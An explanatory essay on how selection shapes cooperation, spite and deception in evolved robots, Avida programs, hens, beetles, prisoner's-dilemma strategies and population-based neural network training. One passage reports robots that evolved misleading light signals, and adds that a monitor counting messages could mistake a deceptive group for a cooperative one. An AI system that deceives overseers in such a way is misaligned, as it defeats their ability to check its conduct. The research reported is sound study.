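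The experiment had three tasks: one with only small tokens, one with only large tokens, and one with six small and four large. In the third task, a robot that pushed a small token got a point that its teammates didn't get, while a robot that pushed a large token gained no lead over them. Cooperating therefore put a robot at a disadvantage relative to the rest of its team. Each combination of task and breeding method had 20 runs of 300 generations.

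| Task | Random teams, copying individuals | Random teams, copying teams | Clones, copying either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tokens | Highest team score | Lowest | In between |
| Large tokens | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| Both | Lower, with mostly small tokens | Lower, with mostly large tokens | Highest, with mostly large tokens |

Random teams did best at the individual task because their populations contained 1,000 different genomes, compared with 100 for clone teams. This advantage disappeared when the researchers gave both kinds of team the same number of genomes and the same number of trials per genome.

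On the task with both kinds of token, random teams collected most of the small tokens and few of the large ones when the researchers copied individuals. When the researchers copied teams, the robots cooperated more and collected a larger proportion of the large tokens, but team selection was so inefficient that the two types of team earned similar total scores.

Clones moved large tokens best, even after the researchers corrected for differences in testing and gave points only to the robots that did the pushing. Waibel and colleagues suggest that robots coordinate more easily with copies of themselves, since a robot in a random team has to work with nine different partners that change every generation.

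A further experiment changed only who received the points. For the first 300 generations, a large token gave five points to each of the two robots that moved it. Unrelated robots, copied individually, evolved to collect a higher proportion of large tokens than small ones. The researchers then divided the same ten points among all ten team members, one each. Cooperation quickly collapsed and the team score fell significantly. A robot could now get its point from a large token while it was moving a small one.

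Rewarding the whole team destroyed teamwork because the researchers were still copying individuals, and a reward that everybody gets can't help one teammate leave more copies than another. This did not happen with clones, or with random teams under team selection. People who train teams of neural networks face a related choice between rewarding the team and rewarding its members. For robots that don't need to specialise, Waibel and colleagues recommend teams of clones as the safe option. They did not test jobs that require different skills, or teams whose members were only partly related.

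### When robots mislead each other

Besides sharing food, robots can help each other by sharing information, in which case selection may favour misleading signals as well as useful ones.

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, put ten simulated robots in an arena with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only when it was very close. It gained a point for each moment at the food and lost one for each at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light did not directly lower its score, but only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others might lose its place.

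Populations of 100 colonies evolved for 500 generations, again with either clones or unrelated robots. The experimenters copied either the best fifth of all robots or every robot in the best fifth of colonies. They compared each combination with control populations whose blue lights did not work.

The lights improved performance in three of the four combinations. In 12 of the 20 populations of clones selected by colony, robots evolved to signal near the food and were attracted to the light. In the other eight, they signalled near the poison and mostly avoided the light. Signalling near the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 against 197. But once either system was well established, none of these populations switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that started signalling in a new place would have confused its colony, so selection preserved the less efficient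 system.

When the robots were unrelated and the experimenters copied individuals, the lights made performance worse. Robots in every population tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction evolved because blue light at first indicated where the food was. The robots initially flashed at random, and many of them gathered at the food, so there was more blue light there. Once robots had evolved to approach the light, a robot could reduce the crowd at the food by flashing somewhere else.

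This behaviour was ruthless towards other robots and inefficient for the colony, which would have collected more food with the lights disabled. The attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, so the deception was gradually losing its effect.

Robots can also keep useful information to themselves. A later experiment, described in *The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009), again started with robots that flashed at random and gave away the location of the food by gathering around it. The robots were competing for the food, so selection soon favoured those that concealed its location. According to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, after about 500 generations, about 60% of the robots never lit up near the food, but about 10% did so most of the time. A third of the robots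 were strongly attracted to blue light, and another third were repelled by it.

Mitri and colleagues explain why the robots did not stop signalling entirely. As fewer robots lit up near the food, light became a poorer guide to the food's location, so a robot gained less by staying dark there. Selection against signalling therefore weakened until mutation reintroduced signalling as fast as selection removed it.

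Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, found that closely related robots evolved signals that reliably showed where the food was, while unrelated robots evolved unreliable ones. How often the robots signalled was a poor guide to how reliable their signals were, so someone who monitored a group by counting its messages could mistake a deceptive group for a cooperative one.

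### Programs that die for their relatives

Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019), in *Suicidal selection*, studied the most extreme form of help, in which a program dies to benefit its relatives. They added an instruction to Avida that had a 5% chance of killing a program each time the program ran it. When a program died this way, any relatives within two squares on the grid had offspring that ran five times as fast. The researchers removed the usual rewards for calculations, so a program could gain extra speed only through another's death.

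Every program had 100 instructions, and two programs counted as relatives if they differed in at most three. After about 2,000 generations, 12.5% of programs attempted to run the suicide instruction. In a control version, where the deaths benefited no other program, the share was 0.09%. Since the two versions were otherwise identical, the benefit to relatives must have caused the difference.

The researchers then varied how many differences relatives could have. They also tested a version in which a death helped relatives indirectly, by slowing the offspring of nearby non-relatives to a fifth of their normal speed. The table gives the share of programs that tried to run the instruction.

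| Differences allowed between relatives | Death helps relatives | Death harms non-relatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.58% | 7.33% |
| 3 | 10.32% | 7.11% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 0.09% |

(The paper gives 12.52% in its main comparison and 10.32% here, for what appears to be the same setting.)

When programs could differ in all 100 instructions and still count as relatives, help reached every neighbour equally, and suicide did not evolve. At intermediate limits, the balance between helping many neighbours and helping only those with the suicide instruction mattered. When suicide first appeared, a death helped about 20 of the 24 neighbouring programs if the limit was three differences, but only about seven if relatives had to be identical. Later in the runs, about 18 of the programs that benefited lacked the suicide instruction when the limit was 100, compared with fewer than five when it was three.

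A broad definition of family therefore extends help to more programs, including free riders, while a narrow one excludes free riders but also useful mutants that carry the suicide instruction. The best limit probably depends on the mutation rate, which determines how quickly relatives diverge. Avida also made recognition perfect and automatic, so programs could not evolve to fake a resemblance.

The harmful version behaved differently because it needed victims. An early death had about 14 victims on average when relatives had to be identical, but only 0.27 when three differences were allowed. Strict recognition therefore made these deaths more damaging from the start and kept out free riders. With a small change of rules, selection for helping relatives had produced programs that killed themselves to harm everyone else.

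### Hens and beetles

Breeders have also selected groups of living animals. Hens in shared cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. A breeder who chooses the hen that lays the most eggs in each cage may be choosing the one that does best at her cagemates' expense.

In 1996 the geneticist William Muir reported an experiment in which he kept or rejected caged families of hens as groups. The hens in each cage had the same father, and their beaks were untrimmed. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the third. Over the experiment, average survival during the year rose from 169 days to 348, and the number of eggs per hen, counting those that died, rose from 91 to 237. Most of the gain in eggs came from keeping hens alive, but living hens also laid more often, on 68% of days, up from 52%.

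Muir's hens became both more productive and less harmful to each other, because pecking had been wasting most of the flock's potential. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of group selection. Cagemates were sisters or half-sisters, so by Hamilton's rule, selection among relatives would also have favoured restraint. Muir also kept the unselected control hens in single cages, where they could not peck each other, so they can't show how much mortality in the shared cages would have changed without selection. James Craig and Muir later compared hens in shared cages and found that the group-selected hens survived better than both unselected hens and a commercial strain, which supported Muir's conclusion.

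In experiments published in 1976 and 1977, the biologist Michael Wade had already shown that group selection can favor behavior that harms group members. He used flour beetles, which eat their own species' eggs and pupae. Each population began with 16 adults, and Wade counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next generation of populations from the largest ones, and in another from the smallest. The two treatments diverged within three or four generations.

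The populations that Wade selected for small size became more cannibalistic. Other traits changed too, including fertility and development time, so cannibalism was only part of the reason the populations were small. It helped because a group whose members eat more of the young ends up with fewer adults. Eating eggs also feeds the beetle that does it, so selection among the beetles within a group need not have opposed cannibalism.

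Muir and Wade both bred from whole groups but scored the groups differently. Muir's score was higher when hens survived and laid eggs, so deadly pecking lowered it. In Wade's small-population treatment, the score was higher when fewer beetles reached adulthood. Group selection favours whatever raises the group's score, whether or not it benefits the members.

### How cooperative teams treat outsiders

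Hamilton's rule covers harm as well as help. Harm makes *b* negative, but *rb* can still exceed *c* if *r* is negative too. *r* is negative when the victims are less likely than a random member of the population to share the attacker's variant. Such harm is spite in Hamilton's classification, and it can spread because the attacker's relatives increase in relative number.

Suppose that a share *p* of a population carries a variant that makes each carrier pay a cost *c* to take *h* copies from a random non-carrier. The average non-carrier then loses *hp*/(1 − *p*) copies, so the variant spreads if:

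*hp* / (1 − *p*) > *c*

If half of the population are carriers, the harm from an attack has to be only slightly greater than the attacker's own loss, but if a tenth are carriers, it has to be more than nine times that loss, because most non-carriers escape attack. Attacking strangers is therefore hard to establish while carriers are rare and easy to maintain once they are common. In Avida, offspring appear next to their parents, so a rare variant can be common in its own neighbourhood, which may have helped the harmful suicides to get started.

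The same reasoning applies to teams, and the number of rival teams matters a great deal. Suppose two teams score 10 each and the breeder gives each a share of the next generation proportional to its score. If one team raises its own score to 11, its share rises from 50% to 11/21, or 52.4%. If it instead sabotages its rival, lowering the rival's score to 9, its share rises slightly more, to 10/19, or 52.6%.

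With 100 such teams, a team that raises its score to 11 gets about 1.099% of the next generation instead of 1%. A team that lowers one rival's score to 9 gets only 1.001%, because the other 98 teams share the benefit. Improving its own score now helps a team about a hundred times as much as lowering a rival's. A breeder who wants cooperative teams that leave each other alone should therefore prefer many competing teams to two, and should avoid tasks in which one team can damage all its rivals at once.

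The robot experiments don't show whether cooperation within a team makes its members more hostile to outsiders, because each team had an arena to itself. *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Eckel, Fatas and colleagues, 2016) describes historical research concluding that conflict between human groups was common enough to support the evolution of altruism within them, especially when a group's survival was at stake. The paper also notes that the effect of competition between groups is hard to test directly with such records. If that conclusion is right, the same selection can produce both altruism towards one's own group and violence towards others.

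Outsiders can suffer even without competition, because a team's score may leave them out. Muir's hens lived with the same few cagemates, and their score counted only survival and eggs in that cage. A family that was gentle with its cagemates but would have attacked any strange hen could have scored as well as one that was gentle with all hens.

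## Repeated encounters, reputation and local interaction

Help can also spread among unrelated members that a breeder copies individually, if those who give help are more likely to receive it. This can happen when partners meet repeatedly, know how each other behaved before, or interact only with their neighbours. Researchers usually study these cases with a game called the prisoner's dilemma.

### The prisoner's dilemma

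In each round, two players choose at the same moment whether to *cooperate* or *defect*. In the simplest version, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*, while defecting does nothing. If *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, a player scores:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | −1 |
| Player defects | 3 | 0 |

Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the partner does, but two cooperators score 2 each while two defectors score 0 each. Many studies use different numbers with the same ranking of outcomes: 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

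In a *well-mixed* population, every member is equally likely to meet every other. If *i* of the *N* members are cooperators, Nowak gives their average scores as:

cooperator: *b*(*i* − 1)/(*N* − 1) − *c*

defector: *bi*/(*N* − 1)

In a population of 100 with 50 cooperators, a cooperator averages 0.48 and a defector 1.52. The defector's advantage is *c* + *b*/(*N* − 1), regardless of the number of cooperators. Defectors therefore eventually take over, and the average score falls from 1 to 0, much as it fell in the earlier example when there were fewer helpers.

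### Meeting again

Suppose that after each round there is a chance *w* that the same two players meet again, so that a match lasts 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. *Tit-for-tat* is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and score (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. A player that always defects gets *b* from a tit-for-tat player in the first round and nothing afterwards. Defectors therefore can't invade a population of tit-for-tat players if (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) is greater than *b*, which simplifies to:

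*w* > *c*/*b*

Biologists call this *direct reciprocity*. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, just over a one-in-three chance of meeting again is enough.

However, this condition only shows that reciprocity can survive once it is common. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses *c* in the first round of each match and never recovers it. Tit-for-tat players do better than defectors only when their share of the population exceeds *c*(1 − *w*)/(*w*(*b* − *c*)). In the example, that share is 50% when *w* is 0.5, but only 5.6% when *w* is 0.9. In a finite population, chance can raise a rare strategy's share above this threshold. Under Nowak's rule for weak selection, a single newcomer is more likely to take over than a variant with no effect on fitness if the threshold is below one third. In the example, this requires *w* to be above 0.6.

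The players also must not know when the match will end. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* points out, mutual defection is the only equilibrium when the number of rounds is known and finite. In the last round, a player has no future cooperation to lose, so it defects. Since both players will defect in the last round regardless of what happened earlier, neither loses future cooperation by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

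### Knowing a partner's record

Two members that never meet again can still cooperate if each knows how the other has treated third parties. Suppose that a cooperator helps everybody except those it knows to be defectors, and that it knows a partner's record with probability *q*. A cooperator then gets *b* − *c* from meeting another cooperator, and a defector gets help from a cooperator only when its record is unknown, which is worth *b*(1 − *q*) on average. Cooperators can resist defectors if:

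*q* > *c*/*b*

This is called *indirect reciprocity*. Cooperation is again harder to start than to sustain, and the threshold share is the same as before, with *q* in place of *w*.

The calculation assumes that records are accurate and that refusing to help a defector doesn't damage a cooperator's own record. The second assumption depends on how observers judge refusals. If they count every refusal as bad, cooperators who refuse to help defectors lose their good reputation, and other cooperators then stop helping them. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated the evolution of rules for judging such behavior under selection at several levels. The rule that emerged gives a good reputation to anyone who helps a good individual or refuses to help a bad one, and a bad reputation to anyone who does the opposite.

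Reputation also requires more of participants than direct reciprocity, because they have to keep track of encounters they weren't part of. Nowak thinks only humans use it in its full complexity, since it depends on language and gossip. Righi and Takács (2018), in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, simulated both kinds of reciprocity on networks. Strategies based on direct experience won as long as their memory was unlimited, but strategies based on reputation could take over when direct memory was flawed or absent.

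### Helping the neighbours

Members may also interact only with those near them. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied populations in which each member occupies a point on a network and has *k* neighbours on average. Their rule, as Nowak reports it, is that selection can favour cooperation if:

*b*/*c* > *k*

These cooperators need no memory. They give up *c* for each neighbour to receive *b*, whoever the neighbour is. Offspring settle near their parents, so cooperators form clusters and mostly help each other, which is another way of producing relatedness.

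A ring, in which everyone has two neighbours, shows where the rule comes from. Suppose a block of cooperators borders a block of defectors.

| Position | Score | Score when *b* = 3 and *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator inside its block | 2*b* − 2*c* | 4 |
| Cooperator at the border | *b* − 2*c* | 1 |
| Defector at the border | *b* | 3 |
| Defector inside its block | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose a random member dies and its two neighbours compete to fill the gap, with the higher scorer more likely to win. If the cooperator at the border dies, a cooperator with 4 points competes against a defector with 3. If the defector at the border dies, a cooperator with 1 point competes against a defector with 0. In both cases the cooperator leads by *b* − 2*c*, so cooperators tend to spread when *b*/*c* is greater than 2, the number of neighbours each member has.

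This result depends on the order of events. Suppose instead that the whole population competes to reproduce, and that each offspring then replaces a random neighbour of its parent. The border now moves only when one of the two members beside it reproduces, and the defector there scores 3 against the cooperator's 1. Defectors therefore win, and a larger benefit would not change this. The rule thus requires members to compete locally for vacant places as well as help their neighbours. It also assumes weak selection, fixed neighbours and a population much larger than *k*. Even under these conditions, a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1 would not be enough to favour cooperation on a square grid, where everyone has four neighbours.

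### Axelrod's tournaments

These conditions compare simple cooperators with simple defectors, but a repeated game allows an enormous number of strategies. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. He received 14 entries for the first tournament and, after publishing the results, 62 for a second. Nowak notes that the simplest strategy, tit-for-tat, won both.

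Tit-for-tat can't beat its partner in a match, because it never defects more often than its partner does. It won Axelrod's tournaments because he ranked programs by their total points across all matches. More aggressive programs beat some of their partners but did badly against each other and against programs that retaliated.

Axelrod then used the results of the second tournament to simulate evolution. Each program's share of the next generation depended on its score against the current mixture of programs. Some programs spread at first by exploiting weaker ones, but they declined as the weaker programs disappeared. Tit-for-tat ended with the largest share.

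A population of three strategies shows the same pattern. Suppose the strategies start with equal shares, play ten-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and leave copies in proportion to their scores.

| Generation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| 10 | 14% | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 1% | 86% |

Anyone who stopped this simulation after five generations would conclude that selection favours defectors. The final state isn't entirely stable. Once the defectors have gone, the other two strategies score the same, so their shares can drift. If unconditional cooperators drifted above 44%, defectors could spread again.

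In 1987 Axelrod published a further study, which used a genetic algorithm to design the strategies. Each genome specified a move for every possible history of the previous three rounds, and he scored the strategies against eight fixed opponents chosen from the tournament. Most runs produced something like tit-for-tat. But in about a quarter of the runs, the evolved strategies did better than tit-for-tat by exploiting one of the eight opponents, though they did somewhat worse against others. When the strategies played each other instead, cooperation fell at first and then recovered as reciprocators spread. The same search could therefore favour exploitation or reciprocity, depending on which opponents the strategies were scored against.

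### Strategies that recover from mistakes

Accidental defections seriously weaken tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they continue to take turns defecting. Each then receives 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, averaging 2.5 instead of the 3 they would get from mutual cooperation. Another accident may restore cooperation or leave both defecting. If accidents are rare but the match is very long, the average falls to 2.25.

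Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied two strategies that cope better. *Generous tit-for-tat* cooperates after its partner defects with probability 1 − *c*/*b*, which is two thirds when the benefit *b* is 3 and the cost *c* is 1. *Win-stay, lose-shift* (also called Pavlov) repeats its last move if that move earned one of the two higher payoffs and otherwise switches. If two players both use win-stay, lose-shift and one defects by accident, it earns 5 and defects again, while its partner earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1, so both switch back to cooperation.

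Win-stay, lose-shift also exploits players that never retaliate. After an accidental defection against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 5 and carries on defecting. This helps keep unconditional cooperators from becoming common enough for defectors to return. But win-stay, lose-shift does badly against defectors, because it cooperates with them every other round and averages 0.5 per round while they average 3. Nowak concludes that tit-for-tat is better at starting cooperation among defectors and win-stay, lose-shift is better at maintaining it. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, compared five strategies and found that a population of win-stay, lose-shift players could resist the other four if *b* was more than twice *c*.

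### The dispute over extortion

By 2012, then, the best-known strategies for the repeated game were largely cooperative. In that year Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, described a way to take an unfair share. An *extortion strategy* guarantees that:

own score − 1 = *χ* × (opponent's score − 1)

Here 1 is the payoff for mutual defection, and *χ*, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. The relation holds on average over a long match, whatever the opponent does and however much it remembers.

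The strategy sets a probability of cooperating for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. When *χ* is 3, one version cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after cooperating with a defector, 7/26 after defecting against a cooperator, and 0 after mutual defection. Against an opponent that always defects, both players score 1. Against an opponent that always cooperates, the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and scores 3.73, while the opponent scores 1.91. The opponent therefore does better by cooperating, even though this benefits the extortioner more.

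Press and Dyson simulated opponents that changed their strategies in small steps, keeping changes that raised their scores. With an extortion factor of 5, every opponent ended up cooperating fully, which gave the extortioner 3.94 and the opponent 1.59. An opponent who understands the situation could refuse to cooperate, hoping the extortioner will settle for less, but this fails if the extortioner never changes its strategy.

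Press and Dyson's result is weaker evidence that evolution favours ruthless systems than it seems, because their extortioner is a fixed player facing a single opponent that adapts. In an evolving population, a successful strategy leaves more copies of itself and so plays against them more often. Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, point out that extortioners do terribly against each other. They never cooperate after mutual defection, so once both have defected, each earns only 1 per round for the rest of the match.

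The long-run scores of the extortioner described above (with a factor of 3) and win-stay, lose-shift show the consequence.

| | Against extortioner | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner scores | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift scores | 1.45 | 3.00 |

The extortioner beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.36 to 1.45 in every match. But win-stay, lose-shift scores more than the extortioner does against either strategy, so in a large population it leaves more copies whatever the mix of the two. Adami and Hintze simulated populations of 1,024 with a related strategy that forces every opponent's score to 2. That strategy beat win-stay, lose-shift by 2.455 to 2 in each match but still died out.

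Mutation also weakened this strategy, because it depends on an exact relation between its four probabilities that most mutations break. Once Adami and Hintze allowed mutations, even a cooperative strategy that had lost to it under exact copying replaced it.

The strategy could do better if its members recognised each other by a tag and cooperated among themselves. Adami and Hintze calculate that it would then drive out unconditional defectors if it started with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors also recognised and helped each other, that threshold would rise to 69%. Rivals might also evolve to fake the tag.

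*From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2013) found that evolution favoured a strategy with the opposite effect. In its simulations, a cooperator gave up 1 point (*c*) to give the other player 3 (*b*), so mutual cooperation was worth 2 points to each. A *generous* strategy guarantees that either both players score 2 or the generous player falls further below 2 than its opponent. One such strategy cooperates with an unconditional defector in 22% of rounds, so it averages −0.22 points per round and the defector averages 0.67. But two generous players score 2 each when they meet, so generous players do better than defectors once they make up more than a seventh of the population.

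A generous player can withstand every possible rival in a large population only if its shortfall is no more than about twice its opponent's. Stewart and Plotkin simulated 1,000 populations of 100 players. Every population started with extortion strategies and could use only strategies that enforce a fixed relation between the two players' scores. On average, the populations evolved to generosity. When Stewart and Plotkin allowed every strategy based on the previous round, populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance, and less time near extortion than expected.

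Extortion can still succeed in very small populations, because a player that beats its opponent has few other rivals, as in the earlier case of two competing teams. Hilbe and colleagues found that this advantage disappeared in populations of more than about ten. In larger populations, extortioners could help cooperation start. They score the same as unconditional defectors when the two meet, so they can become common by chance. The win-stay, lose-shift strategy can then replace them. In *Evolution of extortion in structured populations*, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) describe a similar role for extortion among players who interact only with neighbours, and compare it to a Trojan horse.

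Extortion can also last when two separate populations play each other, because extortioners then never meet their own kind. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and the symbionts living inside them. Neither could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed, but when the symbionts evolved faster, they adapted to their hosts by cooperating, and the hosts ended up with more than 90% of the gains. Evolving slowly helped the hosts because it kept them from switching to outright defection as soon as the symbionts cooperated. Evolving two populations together and updating one much more slowly might create the same conditions.

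Experiments with people fit this explanation. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that computer players using extortion earned more than generous ones when matches were long and people knew they were playing a computer. The computer's strategy was fixed, and only the person adapted. Press and Dyson were right about that kind of match, but the phrase "evolutionary opponent" in their title is misleading if it suggests a population in which the extortioners also have to reproduce.

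### Robots that could have returned favours

In models of this kind, a mutation can usually produce any strategy. In Stewart and Plotkin's broadest simulation, for example, each mutant received four new random probabilities, so a single mutation could always switch a strategy between generosity and defection. André and Nolfi (2016), in *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, tested what happens when reciprocity has to evolve as actual behaviour.

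Pairs of simulated robots collected food in an arena one metre across. Sometimes a robot got stuck and turned from green to blue. It took 2,000 time steps on average to break free by itself, but only 400 if its partner came within a centimetre and stayed there. Helping therefore took time that the partner could have spent collecting food. A genome of 182 connection weights controlled each robot, and robots left offspring in proportion to the food they had collected themselves.

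In one condition each robot worked with random members of a population of 100, and in the other with clones of itself. After 500 generations, André and Nolfi estimated each robot's helping rate, which is its chance of helping per time step. For comparison, they made the stuck partner invisible, so that robots could help only by accident.

| Partners | Helping rate | Rate by accident |
|---|---|---|
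| Strangers | 0.006 | 0.042 |
| Clones | 0.151 | 0.039 |

Robots paired with strangers became efficient at collecting food and helped stuck partners less often than they would have by accident. They avoided stuck partners, probably because robots often can't separate after colliding. When robots paired with clones saw a stuck partner, they stopped collecting food and went to free it, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

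These robots had no memory, so they couldn't return favours. André and Nolfi next gave robots paired with strangers an extra input that showed how often their current partner had helped them when they were stuck. Each pair stayed together for 20,000 time steps, so a robot had many chances to respond. After 2,000 generations in each of ten runs, the robots helped no more than those without memory (the small difference was not significant), and the input had no effect on how much they helped.

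Reciprocity might have failed to evolve because the neural network couldn't produce it, or because it gave no advantage. André and Nolfi ruled out the first explanation by breeding robots for reciprocity. They rewarded robots for helping when the memory input was high and penalised them for helping when it was low. After 1,500 generations they had an efficient reciprocator. They also bred a robot that always helped and one that almost never did, and measured how well each of the three types did with each partner.

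| | With selfish partner | With helper | With reciprocator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish robot | 152 | 205 | 160 |
| Helper | 132 | 198 | 175 |
| Reciprocator | 147 | 203 | 173 |

A selfish robot does better than a helper whether its partner is selfish or a helper, but two helpers do better than two selfish robots, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Reciprocators do slightly worse than selfish robots when they are rare, but do better once they make up about 27% of a mixture of the two.

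André and Nolfi then introduced an average of one ready-made reciprocator per generation into evolving populations. Reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs, and the robots helped each other a good deal. The payoffs suggest why such a small supply was enough. In a mixture of selfish robots and reciprocators, selection would remove at most about one reciprocator every five generations from a population of 100, so the newcomers could accumulate until they passed the threshold. (This ignores mutation, which would damage many of their offspring.)

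### Why the search never got there

The obstacle to evolving reciprocators from the selfish robot was the number of changes needed. When André and Nolfi bred reciprocators to be as similar as possible to the selfish robot, the 62 they obtained differed from it in 25 connection weights on average, and the closest differed in 15. Each weight had about an 8% chance of changing at each birth, so the chance that 15 particular weights all changed in a single birth was about 2 in 10^17, and they would also have had to change to suitable values. Other combinations might have worked too, but the ten runs had only about two million births.

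Evolution normally overcomes this by accumulating small improvements. A robot that is slightly better at finding food collects more of it, so selection keeps the change and later mutations can build on it. But a robot that is slightly inclined to return favours gains nothing if no other robot does favours. The evolved populations did contain a few robots whose helping depended on memory, but these had low fitness. Some were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to eat, and others collided with their partners and couldn't separate. Selection removed these robots before later mutations could improve their behaviour.

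An evolutionary search may therefore be unable to reach a stable cooperative strategy. Selfishness usually increases an individual's payoff from the first mutation, however few others are selfish, and a table of payoffs doesn't show this advantage. The same argument should also apply to complicated forms of exploitation that work only when complete, but ignoring a stuck partner doesn't require anything so complicated.

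This was a single experiment with one type of neural network, and the paper doesn't claim that reciprocity can never evolve. Vampire bats and some other animals do return favours. But the set-up made reciprocity easier than it would often be in practice, because partners stayed together, showed clearly when they needed help and were given a record of past favours. Real robots might also have to evolve ways to recognise and remember partners.

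André and Nolfi tried two ways to make it easier for reciprocity to evolve. They started some populations with robots that always helped, but selection reduced the helping before it could become conditional. In others, each robot met a clone half the time and a stranger the other half for 1,000 generations, then only strangers for another 1,000. Reciprocity didn't evolve in these populations either, because selection still didn't favour the intermediate steps.

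They suggest another route that they didn't test. Robots might first evolve a little cooperation because it benefits each of them individually, in a task where a robot's effort is worth more when its partner also makes an effort. Adjusting its effort to its partner's would then benefit a robot immediately, even if no other robot did the same. Directly rewarding conditional helping produced reciprocators in fewer generations than the unsuccessful runs with memory had lasted, so a breeder doesn't have to wait for such conditions.

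## Population-based training of neural networks

The robots that could have returned favours had 182 connection weights, and only mutation and selection changed them. A modern neural network can have billions of weights, which engineers usually adjust by *gradient descent*. This method estimates how a small change in each weight would affect a training objective, moves all the weights slightly in the direction of improvement, and repeats this many times. Population-based training adds selection to this process.

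### Copying networks while they learn

Gradient descent depends on settings that it doesn't adjust itself, such as the learning rate, which is the size of each step. If the steps are too large, training can fail, and if they are too small, it takes too long. The best size may also change during training. Comparing complete training runs with different settings is slow, so Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed a method that adjusts the settings within a single run. For networks that play games, it works like this:

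1. The computer starts between 10 and 80 networks, each with random weights and settings.
2. Each network trains by gradient descent on its own copy of the game.
3. The computer regularly scores each network by its average reward over its last ten games.
4. After a network has trained for between one and ten million steps of play, the computer compares its score with the others. A network in the bottom 20% takes over the weights and settings of a random member of the top 20%.
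5. The computer multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and the network resumes training.

The paper illustrates the benefit of copying with two tiny networks, each with two weights, *a* and *b*. The true score is 1.2 − (*a*² + *b*²), and both weights started at 0.9. Training improved only *a* in one network and only *b* in the other, so each network on its own got one weight to 0 and scored about 0.4. When the weaker network copied the stronger one every four steps and slightly changed its own direction of training, the search reached the maximum of 1.2, and most of the gain came from the copying.

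A copy inherits everything the stronger network has learned. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during life *Lamarckian*. Population-based training makes random changes only to the settings, and gradient descent changes the weights between copying events, whereas in the robot experiments better weights could arise only by chance. In the Price equation, the learning from gradient descent belongs to the transmission term.

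The training objective can also differ from the score that decides which networks to copy, so learning and selection can push the same network in different directions. In a translation experiment, 32 networks trained on one objective, while selection used BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones. Gradient descent usually can't optimise BLEU directly. The best network scored 22.65, against 22.30 for a carefully tuned network trained without selection.

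On 15 three-dimensional game levels, population-based training reached an average of 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the same number of networks trained without copying. Copying both weights and settings worked better than copying either alone. Populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable results, because the method favours whichever network is ahead at the moment and can get stuck once the population loses its variety. In a population of 40, if one network and its descendants always stay in front, they grow from 1 member to 2, 4 and 8, then gain 8 members a round and take over in about seven rounds.

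The method made training more efficient by giving more computing time to promising networks, but it didn't necessarily make the networks efficient. On one game level, selection gradually increased the number of steps of play that a network processed together before each update. This helped the network learn to use its memory, and the extra computer memory that longer sequences need didn't affect the score. The networks also couldn't harm each other, because each one played alone and could displace another only by outscoring it.

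### Capture the Flag

DeepMind researchers soon applied the method to a game in which the networks did interact. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018; published in *Science* in 2019), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team of two tried to carry the other team's flag back to its own base. Players could tag opponents, who then dropped any flag they were carrying and returned to their own base. The team with more captures after five minutes won.

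The agents learned by *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely if rewards tend to follow them. A single win or loss after 4,500 actions reveals little about which actions helped, and agents that received no other reward learned nothing. The researchers therefore gave each agent internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up the flag, tagging an opponent or having a teammate capture the flag.

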